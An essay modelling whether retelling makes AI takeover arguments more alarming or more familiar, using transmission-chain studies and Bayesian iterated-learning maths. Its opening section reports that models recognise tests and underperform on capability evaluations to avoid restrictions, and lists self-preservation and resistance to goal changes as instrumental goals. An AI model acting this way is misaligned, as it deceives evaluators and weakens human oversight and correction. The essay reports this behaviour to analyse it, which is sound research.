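# Does retelling make AI risk arguments more alarming or more familiar?

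## Two predictions about what retelling does to an AI takeover argument

An AI takeover argument concludes that AI systems could come to act against human wishes and take control from people. Written versions often run to many pages, with evidence and qualifications. Someone who repeats the argument to a colleague gives a much shorter version from memory, and a colleague who repeats it in turn has only that shorter version to work from.

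Research on retelling supports two predictions about what happens to an AI takeover argument as people pass it on. The argument may grow more frightening with each retelling, because people notice and repeat bad news more readily than good news, and the public would end up more alarmed than its writers. It may also turn into a more ordinary warning, because people understand a message partly through what they already expected to hear. The public would then worry about jobs, or about criminals with new tools, rather than about machines seizing control.

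### A short takeover argument

The argument fits into four steps.

1. Developers train AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule, and training can leave a system with goals that nobody chose.
2. Almost any goal gives a system reason to keep its resources and avoid shutdown, because a system that someone has switched off achieves nothing.
3. Developers test their systems, but a test may miss the problem if the system can recognise it as a test.
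4. A capable enough system with such goals could slip through, and people could lose control of it for good.

Researchers have studied each step. For step one, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, gives a small example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that stayed in the same place throughout training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, which nobody had intended.

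Step two rests on the idea of an instrumental goal, something worth having because it helps with nearly everything else. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, illustrates this with a driver who must get fuel to reach another city. Its list of instrumental goals for an AI system includes self-preservation, resistance to changes to its goals, and power.

The evidence for step three is the most recent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, and in some experiments they scored lower on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that test results have become less trustworthy.

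Experts disagree most about step four. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome. Others expect AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The online list *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* presents a similar argument alongside objections to it. For instance, greater competence may not beat every other kind of power, and the argument also seems to apply to corporations, which few people regard as a threat to human survival.

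A full version of the argument therefore contains a mechanism (steps one to three), a conclusion (step four) and a good deal of doubt. Nobody can fit all of that into half a minute of conversation, so what the listener understands depends heavily on which part the speaker leaves out. If the speaker omits step one, the listener has to supply another source for the bad goals, most obviously a bad person, and the argument becomes one about misuse. If the speaker gives only the conclusion, the listener could mistake "AI could take over" for "AI could take over our jobs".

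### Two invented retellings

Suppose the argument passes through six people. The two endings below are invented, to show what each prediction would look like. In the first, the sixth person tells a friend:

> "The AIs already know when someone is testing them, so they behave until they get out. They have their own plans, and nobody will be able to switch them off. The people building them think it could kill everyone, and they're still going."

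This is still a takeover argument. Steps two to four are recognisable, and so is a rough form of step one ("their own plans"). But the certainty has changed. "May" has become "already", the experts who doubt step four are no longer mentioned, and death has replaced loss of control.

In the second invented ending, the sixth person says:

> "AI is getting ahead of the companies that make it. They don't test it properly before they put it out. A lot of people will lose their jobs, and criminals are already using it to rip people off."

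This version also keeps traces of the original, since the tests are still flawed and people still lose something. But the system no longer has goals of its own, and the harm comes from employers and criminals. Each change is a fair guess at what a half-heard sentence meant, so a person who made them would not feel they had changed the subject.

### Chains, priors and negativity bias

Researchers study this process with transmission chains, also called serial reproduction or diffusion chains. One person receives a message and passes it to a second, who passes it to a third, and the experimenters record every version. *From Storytelling to Facebook* (Acerbi, 2022) compares the method to the game of broken telephone. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett pioneered it in the early 1930s with a Native American story, which his British participants gradually reshaped to fit their own culture.

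Participants in a laboratory chain generally cannot decline to pass the message on, whereas people in ordinary life repeat some things and let others drop. When Acerbi compared retelling a story with deciding whether to share it, negative content had an advantage in both cases, but content about threats had an advantage only in retelling. Another study gives its finding in its title, *Belief-consistent information is most shared despite being the least surprising*. A takeover argument that would survive in a laboratory chain could still die out in ordinary life because the people who hear it choose not to repeat it.

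The prediction about familiarity depends on the listener's prior, which is the probability he or she gives each possible claim before hearing the message. For example, a listener who learns that a friend is worried about AI might at first put 60% on a worry about jobs, 30% on criminals and 10% on machines taking control (these numbers are invented). If the friend then gives a hurried account that could fit any of the three, the listener will probably conclude that the friend is worried about jobs, and will sincerely report that. A clear and detailed account can outweigh the prior, but a vague one barely changes it.

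A prior of this kind is about what the speaker is likely to mean, not whether the claim is true. A listener who thinks an AI takeover is impossible may still expect to hear about one, because it is a common film plot. 80,000 Hours concedes that any specific scenario "will sound like sci-fi". So the familiar version of the argument need not be about jobs. For some listeners it will be a story about machines that hate people, which keeps the takeover but leaves out the reasoning meant to make it credible.

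Iterated learning is a model of a whole chain of such listeners. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked the model out for languages. A learner hears some sentences, infers which language could have produced them, and speaks that language to the next learner. When people retell an argument, each listener infers which claim the speaker had in mind and restates it in new words, without going back to the original. Griffiths and Kalish showed that, under certain assumptions about how learners choose a language, a long chain settles at what the learners expected from the start. They suggest that information passed on in this way "will ultimately come to mirror the minds of the learners".

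The prediction that retelling makes a takeover argument more alarming rests on negativity bias, the tendency to notice, remember, believe or pass on bad news more readily than good news. In *The sky is falling*, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues found that when stories were retold along 92 chains of four people, negative events outlasted positive ones and ambiguous events took on a more negative meaning. Both could happen to a takeover argument, because it includes reassurances that a speaker can forget and phrases such as "could lose control", which leave open how likely the loss is and how bad it would be.

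### Alarm and content

To compare the two predictions, it helps to measure a message's alarm (how threatening it is) separately from its content (which claims it makes, including which AI risk it names and by what mechanism). Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) made this distinction in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, for which they recorded conversations about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent. To measure content, they identified 61 units of information and followed each one as it passed from person to person along the chains. To measure alarm, which they call the "signal", they had coders mark each sentence as negative, positive or neutral towards triclosan, then calculated the share of non-neutral sentences that were negative.

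That share can rise even when the next speaker invents nothing and mentions fewer dangers. Suppose someone explains the takeover argument with four statements about danger and two reassuring ones, for example that many experts doubt it and that engineers are improving the tests. Four of the six statements are alarming, or 67%. If the next speaker repeats three of the dangers and forgets both reassurances, the share rises to 100%.

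The measure is also poorly suited to this topic because it counts negative sentences without weighing their severity. "AI could end the human race" and "AI will put my cousin out of work" each count once. A retelling that replaces extinction with unemployment can therefore score as more alarming than the original if it has more negative sentences, even though it describes a far smaller harm. Chain experiments with takeover arguments would benefit from also asking readers how serious the described harm is.

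A topic label is too coarse to measure content, since the film version and the four-step version are both "about takeover". *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks spoken arguments about AI risk into numbered premises and conclusions. One example, from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, has four premises, including that a personal AI assistant will filter out persuasive attacks much as a spam filter does. Its conclusion is that catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. Coders could score a retold takeover argument the same way, by checking which of the four steps remain and whether they still connect.

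Alarm can go up or down along a chain, and the takeover claim can stay or give way to another worry. That makes four outcomes, with an invented final version for each:

| Alarm | Takeover claim | Invented final version |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Kept | "The AIs are hiding what they want, and when they move we're finished." |
| Up | Replaced | "AI will wipe out every job." |
| Down | Kept | "AI might get out of our control one day, but most experts doubt it and the tests are improving." |
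| Down | Replaced | "AI gets things wrong, so check what it tells you, but it's mostly useful." |

Negativity bias mainly concerns the first column, and the theory of priors, for this topic, mainly concerns the second. Both can be right about the same chain of retellings. "AI will wipe out every job" is blunter than the original argument and drops all its qualifications, but it is also a worry that needs no explanation. People who expect the public to panic about AI and people who expect it to miss the point may be describing the same retelling.

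The two theories overlap, though. Listeners also have priors about how dangerous AI is, so the theory of priors predicts that alarm should move toward the level the audience already expected. Negativity bias also applies to content, because a takeover is the worst news in the message and should outlast the milder claims around it. An experiment could find the theories in conflict at these two points.

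### Evidence that would tell the predictions apart

If the original message is calm and its audience is already worried, both theories predict that alarm will rise, so the result can't distinguish between them. The triclosan chains have this problem. Participants did not know what triclosan was, so Moussaïd and colleagues measured their prior views of chemicals in food and cosmetics instead. The average rating was already about 0.65 on a scale from 0 (no danger) to 1 (extreme danger). Negative statements took up a growing share of the conversation, but people who started out worried might have produced that growth without any general preference for bad news.

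The two predictions can be tested with an argument that is more alarming than its audience expects. If retelling favors bad news, the argument should stay as alarming or become more so. If listeners' expectations determine the outcome, it should become less alarming, moving toward the level they expected beforehand.

The same reasoning applies to content when the original is less familiar than its audience expects. Experimenters could test this by putting a takeover claim and a milder, better-known worry into one message. If listeners' expectations determine what gets retold, steps two and three should fade early, and jobs or scams should take up more of each successive version, perhaps even in chains whose original never mentioned them. If listeners favour the most frightening claim, the takeover should survive and the milder worry should drop out.

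Another test is to start several chains with different messages but the same kind of audience. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* describes earlier chains in which people learned mathematical relationships from one another and ended at preferred forms, such as a straight upward line, whatever relationship the first person had seen. If priors determine the outcome, chains about AI that begin with a takeover and chains that begin with job losses should likewise end up close together. A second test is to keep the message fixed and change the audience. The takeover claim should survive among AI safety researchers on either theory, because they already know all four steps, so the informative comparison is with people who have never encountered the claim.

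The theory of priors describes where a long chain ends, but many experiments use chains of only three or four people. A chain that short can show which way a message is moving, though it may stop well before the message has settled.

### The missing experiment

No published chain experiment appears to have used an AI takeover argument. Searches of the preprint server arXiv and the web in late 2026 found none, though they did not cover forums and news sites separately. The closest match was *Lost Before Translation* (2026), which put texts through 100 rounds of retelling by language models and then had people read either the original or the final version. Another chain study, *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing* (2026), has people and AI systems share the work of writing a story and does not deal with AI risk.

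There is a little evidence on how the argument affects people who read it first-hand. In a small pilot study, Noah C. Wilson gave people a three-minute explainer on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and 52% became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. This suggests that an original can raise concern in its first reader, but participants didn't have to explain it to anyone else, so the pilot doesn't show what a second or tenth person would have heard. Evidence on that has to come from retelling chains about chemicals, short stories and social stereotypes, and from surveys of what people already expect from AI.

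## Theory of convergence: why a long chain ends at what its listeners already expected

Griffiths and Kalish proved their result for any number of competing claims, but two are enough to show why it holds. Let one be the takeover claim and the other a familiar worry, such as criminals misusing AI. Using invented numbers, suppose every listener starts with the same prior, a 10% chance that someone who brings up the dangers of AI means a takeover and a 90% chance that they mean the familiar worry.

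### One listener

The speaker gives a short account of one of the two claims, but may put it badly, or the listener may only half hear it. Fidelity is the probability that the listener receives the version the speaker meant to pass on. If fidelity is 90% and the speaker means a takeover, the listener receives an account that sounds like a takeover nine times in ten and like the familiar worry one time in ten. The same error rate applies when the speaker means the familiar worry, though negativity bias would make the two rates differ.

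The listener now has to work out what the speaker meant. Bayes' rule combines the account with the prior:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here $h$ is a claim the speaker might hold and $d$ is the account the listener received. The prior is $P(h)$, and $P(d \mid h)$ is the probability that a speaker who holds $h$ would leave the listener with $d$. The posterior, $P(h \mid d)$, is the listener's probability for each claim after hearing the account.

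*Model 16*, a chapter of an online tutorial on modelling cultural evolution, illustrates the rule with a headache. It assumes that brain tumours cause headaches almost as reliably as dehydration does (80% against 90%), while indigestion rarely causes them. But the sufferer often gets dehydrated and has never had a tumour, so the priors are 40% for dehydration, 10% for a tumour and 50% for indigestion. Once the headache starts, the probability of dehydration rises to about 74% and that of a tumour to only 16%. The frightening explanation remains much less likely, even though it fits the evidence nearly as well, because its prior was much lower.

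The takeover claim has the same handicap. Out of 100 speakers, ten mean a takeover, and nine of them get it across. The other 90 mean the familiar worry, but nine of them garble it and sound as if they mean a takeover. Only half of the 18 accounts that sound like a takeover were meant that way, so a listener who hears one should put 50% on a takeover. The other 82 accounts sound like the familiar worry, and one of them was meant as a takeover, so a listener who hears one of these should put about 1.2% on a takeover.

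An undecided listener still has to say something to the next person. Griffiths and Kalish first assume that listeners sample from the posterior, adopting each claim with its posterior probability. A listener who gives the takeover claim a 50% probability therefore retells it half the time. Psychologists have often observed people matching their choices to probabilities in this way.

### From one listener to a chain

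Two numbers now describe every step. If the speaker means a takeover, the listener ends up with the takeover claim with probability 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 1.2%, or about 45%. If the speaker means the familiar worry, the listener ends up with the takeover claim with probability 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 1.2%, or about 6%. Griffiths and Kalish put such numbers into a transition matrix, a table of the chances of moving from one person's claim to the next person's:

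| Speaker means | Listener adopts takeover | Listener adopts familiar worry |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 45.1% | 54.9% |
| Familiar worry | 6.1% | 93.9% |

Each listener hears only the previous speaker, so the same matrix applies again and again. After two listeners, the takeover claim can have survived both steps (45.1% × 45.1%), or it can have disappeared and come back by mistake (54.9% × 6.1%). Together these give about 24%. Repeating the calculation for different levels of fidelity, always starting from a speaker who holds the takeover claim, gives its probability further along:

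| Fidelity | After 1 listener | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 | Long chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 13% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 45% | 24% | 15% | 11% | 10% |
| 99% | 91% | 82% | 75% | 62% | 10% |

The last column is the same in every row. Fidelity sets the speed and the prior sets the end.

Each person in a chain holds either the takeover claim or the familiar worry, not a mixture of the two. The 10% at the end of a long chain is the share of chains in which the last person holds the takeover claim, or the share of people who hold it in one very long chain. At 90% fidelity, the takeover claim lasts for fewer than two people in a row on average, and the familiar worry for about sixteen. The takeover claim can also appear in a chain that starts with the familiar worry, where its probability is 6% after one listener and rises towards 10%.

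Griffiths and Kalish extend the result to a large population in which each person learns from one other person chosen at random. The 10% then becomes the share of people who hold the takeover claim.

### Why the chain stops at the prior

A chain's stationary distribution is the mix of claims that one more round of retelling leaves unchanged. The prior is such a mix. Suppose that 100 speakers match it, so that ten mean a takeover and ninety mean the familiar worry. As before, their listeners hear 18 accounts that sound like a takeover and 82 that sound like the familiar worry. Nine of the 18 listeners adopt the takeover claim, and so does one of the 82, for a total of ten, the same as among the speakers.

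The general proof is the same count in symbols. Write $q_{ij}$ for the probability that a listener adopts claim $i$ when the speaker holds claim $j$. It sums over every account the listener might receive:

$$q_{ij} = \sum_d P(i \mid d)\,P(d \mid j)$$

If the speakers' claims follow the prior, the probability that a listener adopts claim $i$ is

$$\sum_j q_{ij}\,P(j) = \sum_d P(i \mid d)\sum_j P(d \mid j)\,P(j) = \sum_d P(i \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid i)\,P(i) = P(i)$$

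The third step is Bayes' rule, and the last uses the fact that the listener always receives some account, so the probabilities $P(d \mid i)$ add up to one. The argument does not depend on fidelity, the number of claims or their subject.

Informally, the chain converges because the first speaker's evidence enters it only once and weakens with each retelling, while every new listener brings the same prior expectations.

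The proof shows that once the distribution of claims matches the prior, it stays there. For the chain to reach the prior from any starting claim, retelling must be able to turn each claim into every other eventually. With perfect fidelity this can't happen, because nobody mishears and the first claim lasts forever. A prior of zero blocks change in one direction. Listeners who give the takeover claim no chance will never adopt it, however clear the account, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior. Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of a prior as the amount of evidence a person would need before adopting a claim. On that reading, a listener with a 10% prior needs a good deal of convincing that the speaker means a takeover.

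### How quickly the first message stops mattering

The speed of convergence depends on the matrix's second eigenvalue. With two claims, this is one minus the sum of the two switching probabilities, which at 90% fidelity gives 1 − 0.549 − 0.061 = 0.39. Each listener shrinks the gap between the takeover claim's probability and its prior to 39% of its previous size. The probability starts at 100%, which is 90 points above the prior, so after $n$ listeners it is 10% + 90% × 0.39ⁿ. At 99% fidelity the eigenvalue is about 0.90, so the gap closes more slowly. The probability comes within one point of the prior after five listeners at 90% fidelity and after 42 at 99%.

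Few real chains of retelling reach 42 people. If people pass the takeover argument on carefully, what the fifth or sixth person hears may still be far from the theorem's end point. Everyone who reads the original is a first listener, so a widely read article can keep the claim well above its prior as long as new readers keep arriving.

*A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2005), which contains an earlier and shorter version of the proof, gives a general rule that the chain reaches the prior faster when each learner receives less informative evidence. Vague accounts therefore bring the chain to the prior faster even when nobody mishears them. Suppose fidelity is 99%, but half of all accounts are remarks like "AI could get really bad", which fit both claims equally well. After five listeners the takeover claim is at 12%, compared with 62% if all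 the accounts were clear.

Repetition has the opposite effect. If each speaker, at 90% fidelity, explains the claim twice, in different ways that a listener could mishear independently, the takeover claim is at 27% after five listeners instead of 11%. Repeating the same sentence would probably do much less, since whatever garbled it the first time would garble it again.

### Listeners who pick the likeliest reading

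Instead of sampling a claim from the posterior, a listener can pick the most probable one, which gives the best chance of being right. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, studied chains of such listeners and found that transmission can magnify weak biases.

In the two-claim example with a low fidelity of 80%, a listener who hears an account that sounds like a takeover gives the takeover claim a 31% probability. A listener who samples would adopt the claim about three times in ten, but one who picks the likeliest reading never would. In a chain of listeners who pick the likeliest reading, the claim therefore disappears at the first listener and never returns, so its final probability is zero even though its prior is 10%.

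Above 90% fidelity the same habit protects the takeover claim. An account that sounds like a takeover now makes it the likelier reading, so the listener always accepts it. At 99% fidelity the claim is still at 95% after five listeners, against 62% with sampling. Each claim then goes astray once in a hundred retellings, with no preference for either, and a very long chain ends at 50/50. The prior has dropped out altogether. (At exactly 90% the two readings tie, and a listener who tosses a coin ends up at about 8%.)

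But that 50/50 result holds only if every account points clearly to one claim. If one account in ten is vague enough to fit both claims, listeners take all the vague ones to mean the familiar worry, and the takeover claim's long-run share falls from 50% to about 8%, just below its prior.

Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, found a similar sensitivity with three hypotheses that had priors of 70%, 20% and 10%. When each listener heard one statement and picked the most likely hypothesis, the chain settled at one third for each, as though there had been no prior. When each listener heard two statements, the chain settled at 83%, 15% and 3%, which is more uneven than the prior.

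Griffiths and Kalish leave open whether people sample from the possible readings of what they hear or always choose the likeliest one. In a conversation about AI, the difference matters most when the account is short and sloppy. Listeners who sample would still sometimes pass on a takeover claim, while those who always choose the likeliest reading would turn every such claim into a story about criminals.

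### Evidence from outside the chain

So far each listener has learned only from the previous speaker. But people who talk about AI also use it, read about it and get scam emails. Perfors and Navarro (2014) added this kind of outside input to a model of language, where speakers talk about things that both sides can see. According to the summary in *When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2018), the chain then ends closer to the posterior that listeners would reach from the state of the world, instead of at the prior.

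Suppose that every listener in the two-claim example has also seen a news item that triples the odds of the takeover reading against the familiar worry. The odds go from 10:90 to 30:90, and the chain now ends at 25%. If the item instead favors the familiar worry by the same factor, the odds become 10:270 and the chain ends at under 4%. Fidelity still affects only how fast the chain gets there. In this model, then, the long-run share of the takeover claim depends on what later listeners see or expect, not on how vivid the first message is.

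Problems start when people treat an opinion based on evidence they already share as independent evidence. Navarro and colleagues illustrate this with twelve jurors who take a straw poll by passing round a notepad. The paper is so thin that each juror can see the previous juror's vote pressed into the page. All of them heard the same trial, and each starts out 60% inclined towards the plaintiff. But each also treats the previous juror's vote as new evidence that is right 90% of the time.

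A juror who sees a vote for the defendant switches to the plaintiff with probability 0.142, and one who sees a vote for the plaintiff switches to the defendant with probability 0.069. The share of plaintiff votes therefore settles at 0.142 / (0.142 + 0.069), or about 67%. The jurors count the trial twice, once directly and once through a neighbour whose vote came from the same trial, so they get no new facts about the case. They also tend to vote as a block. The most common outcome is twelve votes for the plaintiff, followed by twelve for the defendant.

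This breaks the proof's assumption that listeners know how speakers produce their accounts. The error strengthens whichever view was already ahead. With a 10% prior for a takeover and the same misplaced trust in the neighbour, the probability in the jury calculation settles at about 2%. Something similar could happen when a person hears the same worry about AI from three friends and counts it as three pieces of evidence, although all three got it from one podcast.

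### Listeners who hear several people

Most people hear about AI from more than one person before they say anything about it themselves. *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009) changes the model to allow for this. Each learner in a very large population hears several statements, each from a randomly chosen member of the previous generation, and then samples a single language from the posterior.

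Learners started evenly split between two languages, with a 60% prior for one of them and a 5% error rate. When each heard one statement, the favoured language ended at 60%, as the original theorem predicts. It ended at 82% with two statements and 98% with three. With three statements, a 51% prior also produced 98%, so the strength of the preference hardly mattered.

The cause is a bias towards the majority. Suppose a learner hears two statements from one of two languages and one from the other. With 5% errors, the odds in favour of the majority language are 19 to one, rather than two to one, before taking the learner's prior into account. Learners therefore choose the majority language more often than its share of the statements, so the majority grows with each generation.

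The starting point can therefore also have a permanent effect, which never happens in the simple chain. In Smith's three-statement example, the favoured language wins only if at least about 45% of the population speaks it at the start. Below that, the other language takes over and stays.

Smith's equation can be applied to the takeover claim, with its 10% prior, in a community where each listener hears three people. At 90% fidelity, only about 2% of the community ends up holding the claim, even if everybody held it at first. At 99% fidelity, more than 99% end up holding it if more than about 58% did at the start, and otherwise fewer than 1% do. Researchers who discuss the argument carefully with one another could therefore keep it indefinitely, while the same argument, passed on just as carefully, would almost vanish from a public in which few people held it at first.

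Smith's learners, however, assume that everything they hear comes from a single language, and he notes that the original result might return if learners understood that speakers differ. Ferdinand and Zuidema trace their version of the problem to the same mismatch, because a mixture of two speakers' statements fits none of the hypotheses their learners consider. People know that one friend may fear job losses and another a takeover, so the departure from the original result should be strongest when a listener lumps everything together as "what people are saying about AI".

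### Audiences that do not share a prior

The proof also assumes that everyone in the chain has the same prior, which is not true of any audience for an AI argument. This is the assumption Navarro and colleagues examined most closely. In their simulations, chains whose members had different priors often did not end at the average of those priors.

In the first simulation, each learner hears ten sentences of an invented language, some of which follow a grammatical rule, and then produces ten sentences for the next learner. The first learner hears five that follow the rule. Learners with a weak bias expect 67% of sentences to follow it, and a chain of only these learners settles at 67%. Learners with a strong bias expect 9%, and their chain settles at 9%. When each learner is equally likely to be of either kind, the average expectation is 38%, but the chain settles at 27%.

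The two groups differ in how much evidence it takes to move them. The weak prior carries the weight of three sentences and the strong prior the weight of eleven. After hearing five rule-following sentences out of ten, a weakly biased learner expects 7 out of 13, or 54%, while a strongly biased learner expects 6 out of 21, or 29%. This difference adds up over many steps. In the mixed chain, the weakly biased learners follow the rule only 36% of the time, compared with their own 67%, while the strongly biased learners go from 9% to 17.5%.

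The same model can describe talk about AI if a rule-following sentence stands for a remark that mentions loss of control. People who half expect such remarks and adjust to what they hear will end up talking more like people who are sure that talk about AI is all about jobs.

A small minority can have the same effect. Navarro and colleagues simulated a population in which 95% of learners had no preference about the rule, while 5% were very confident that almost every sentence would follow it. The average prior was about 52%, yet the chain settled at nearly 80%. The equations give about that figure when each learner hears about 100 sentences, but about 61% when each hears ten, so the minority's influence depends on how much people pass on. When the learners picked the most likely hypothesis instead of sampling, almost everyone had adopted the rule by the hundredth step.

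In the model, a few determined AI safety researchers could bring the public round to the takeover claim, but determined sceptics, or people certain that the real issue is jobs, have the same power. Opposed groups can also cancel out. In a further set of simulations, Navarro and colleagues gave every learner a different prior and compared six arrangements. The learners became more alike in all six, but their average belief moved noticeably in only one, where the most extreme learners were also the most confident and were mostly on one side. Ferdinand and Zuidema's mixed samplers did settle at a simple average, which Navarro and colleagues attribute to their priors all being equally strong.

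It is also hard to predict which parts of a message will change. When Navarro and colleagues simulated people sorting objects into two groups, mixing different kinds of learner barely changed the average tendency to put similar objects together, but it greatly distorted their preferences about the relative size of the groups. Similarly, a mixed audience for AI arguments might agree on which risk it is discussing, while its view of how likely that risk is drifts towards the view of its most stubborn members.

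Navarro and colleagues then tested the idea with people. Before Australia's 2016 election, they asked 320 participants, a mix of American online workers and students in Sydney, who would be prime minister afterwards: Malcolm Turnbull, Bill Shorten, John Howard or Gordon Brown. Howard had retired, and Brown was a former prime minister of Britain. Each participant first read a randomly chosen recommendation from an imaginary friend who followed Australian politics closely but had been drinking. Another 80 people gave their probabilities without any advice.

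The Americans without advice gave the names almost equal probabilities, from 21% to 29%. The Australians gave Turnbull 47% and Shorten 35%. With advice, 60% of the Americans followed the friend's recommendation, while 58% of the Australians chose Turnbull whatever the friend recommended.

The researchers built artificial chains from these answers by randomly drawing each next person from the participants who had received the previous person's choice as advice. In all-American chains, the most common answer was Gordon Brown, at 42%, although only 23% of Americans without advice had chosen him. So even this group did not settle at its members' reported expectations. Once 10 to 20% of a chain's participants were Australian, Turnbull became the most common answer. In chains that were 90% Australian, the few remaining Americans chose Turnbull 47% of the time.

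Nobody in this experiment retold anything, and each message was a single name, which is much easier to pass on than an argument. The stubborn group was also the one that knew the subject, so the Americans were right to listen to it. A member of the public who hears confident people disagree about AI takeover can't tell so easily who knows best.

The result also makes it harder to interpret laboratory chains used to discover what people expect. If participants differ, the final version may mostly reflect the few who were hardest to persuade. Outside the laboratory, others may not listen to those few at all. Navarro and colleagues report early work in which learners could decide whom to trust, and the population often split into groups that talked only among themselves. If that happens with AI risk, researchers who are sure of the takeover claim will have little influence on anyone else, and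 each group's retellings will drift towards its own expectations.

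## Theory of amplification: what a bias toward bad news adds to the model

The convergence proof leaves out whether a claim is frightening. Bad news could gain an advantage at four points in a chain of retellings: listeners could be more likely to expect it, believe it more readily, remember and reproduce it better, or be more likely to repeat it.

The convergence theory already accounts for bias in what listeners expect. Suppose years of films about rebellious machines have raised every listener's prior for the takeover claim from 10% to 30%. A long chain of retellings then ends at 30% instead of 10%, as the proof requires. The films caused that increase before the retelling began.

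The other three biases operate during the retelling, and each breaks an assumption of the proof. If memory or speech is biased, listeners misjudge how speakers produce their accounts. If belief is biased, listeners no longer weigh the evidence by Bayes' rule. If some people choose to stay silent, the people who speak are no longer typical of the people who listened.

However, job losses, scams and takeovers are all bad news. A general preference for bad news would give all three an advantage over reassuring claims. It would favour the takeover claim over a familiar worry only if people also preferred the worse of two warnings.

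### When the worse news comes across more reliably

Suppose people do favor bad news when they speak and remember. Someone who means a takeover gets it across 95% of the time, because it is vivid, but someone who means the familiar worry gets it across only 80% of the time. For instance, a listener might hear "Criminals are using AI to break into banks" as "AI is breaking into banks". The listener doesn't know about this imbalance and still assumes that both claims get across 90% of the time.

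The listener therefore still assigns a 50% probability to the speaker having meant a takeover after an account that sounds like one, and about 1.2% after an account that sounds like the familiar worry. The bias changes only how often the listener hears each account. If the speaker means a takeover, the listener adopts that claim with probability 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 1.2%, or about 48%. If the speaker means the familiar worry, the listener adopts the takeover claim with probability 0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 1.2%, or about 11%, compared with 6% without the bias.

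A long chain settles where the takeover claim loses as many people as it gains:

$$\frac{0.110}{0.110 + 0.524} \approx 17\%$$

The end point has risen from 10% to about 17%. At that level, out of 100 people, 17 hold the takeover claim and about nine of them fail to pass it on, while about nine of the people listening to the other 83 adopt it by mistake.

This is a rise above the prior, but not above the original message. In a chain that starts with the takeover claim, the claim still falls to 48% after one listener, 28% after two and 21% after three, compared with 45%, 24% and 15% without the bias. The bias matters more in a chain that starts with the familiar worry, since about one such chain in six eventually ends with someone warning of a takeover that the first speaker never mentioned.

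### Why biased speech has a ceiling

Biased speech can't raise the takeover claim's long-run share above 50%, the posterior after hearing the alarming version. Even if every account sounded like a takeover, each listener would give that reading only a 50% probability and would adopt it half the time. The long-run share is always an average of 50% and 1.2%, weighted by how often each kind of account occurs. In the example, 33% of accounts sound like a takeover, which gives a share of 17%. Biased speech can push that 33% towards 100%, which moves the share towards 50%.

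The ceiling depends on how much listeners trust what they hear. With the same biased speakers (95% and 80%) and the same 10% prior, a change in the fidelity that listeners assume gives these results:

| Fidelity listeners assume | Ceiling for the takeover claim | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 31% | 11% |
| 90% | 50% | 17% |
| 99% | 92% | 59% |

Biased speakers have far more influence on listeners who assume that a friend's account is almost certainly accurate than on wary listeners. Listeners who know about the bias remove that influence. If they assumed the correct rates of 95% and 80%, they would give the takeover reading 34.5% instead of 50% after hearing an account that sounds like a takeover, and the chain would return to 10%. This kind of amplification therefore requires listeners who don't allow for the bias. People do allow for exaggeration from a friend known for it, but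 they may not know about exaggeration that happened three retellings ago.

The ceiling also depends on listeners sampling from their posterior. If they always pick the most likely reading and assume 99% fidelity, the prior doesn't affect the result, as before, and the takeover claim ends at 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80%. If they assume 80% fidelity, the claim disappears, however vividly speakers describe it.

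### Warnings and belief

Research on negativity bias mostly concerns attention, memory and motivation. In *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014) point out that belief is a separate matter, since a person can remember a warning and still think it false. They propose that people more readily believe information about hazards than information about benefits.

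Fessler and colleagues compare the harm done by two mistakes. Someone who wrongly dismisses a warning that a plant is poisonous may die, while someone who wrongly believes such a warning only misses a meal. Mistakes about benefits have no such consistent pattern, because either a missed opportunity or a wasted effort can be worse. Fessler and colleagues compare the mind to a smoke detector, which manufacturers set to go off too easily because a false alarm over burnt toast does much less harm than a missed fire. They conclude that natural selection should have made people lean towards believing warnings.

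To test this, they took ten facts and wrote each one in two ways, once emphasising the hazard and once the benefit. For example, a statement that some percentage of people who do something are harmed can be reworded to say that the rest get the benefit without the harm. They told 202 American volunteers that the statements came from the news media and asked how likely each was to be true, on a scale from 1 to 7. No participant saw both versions of the same fact. The hazard versions averaged 4.74 and the benefit versions 4.34.

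The 0.4-point gap is modest but reliable, and did not depend on any single statement. In a second study, the bias was strongest among people who believe the world is dangerous. Fessler and colleagues also found that hazards outnumber benefits in a collection of urban legends and in supernatural beliefs from a representative sample of the world's cultures. Those collections can't show that belief is the cause, because hazards would also accumulate if they were more memorable or exciting.

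It is uncertain how far this extends to warnings about an AI takeover. The argument for heeding warnings works best when the listener can take an easy precaution, such as not eating the plant, and there is no obvious equivalent for a takeover. The experiment also compared hazards with benefits, not strange hazards with ordinary ones. The bias would help a warning about AI scams just as much, and listeners would have to accept much less to believe it.

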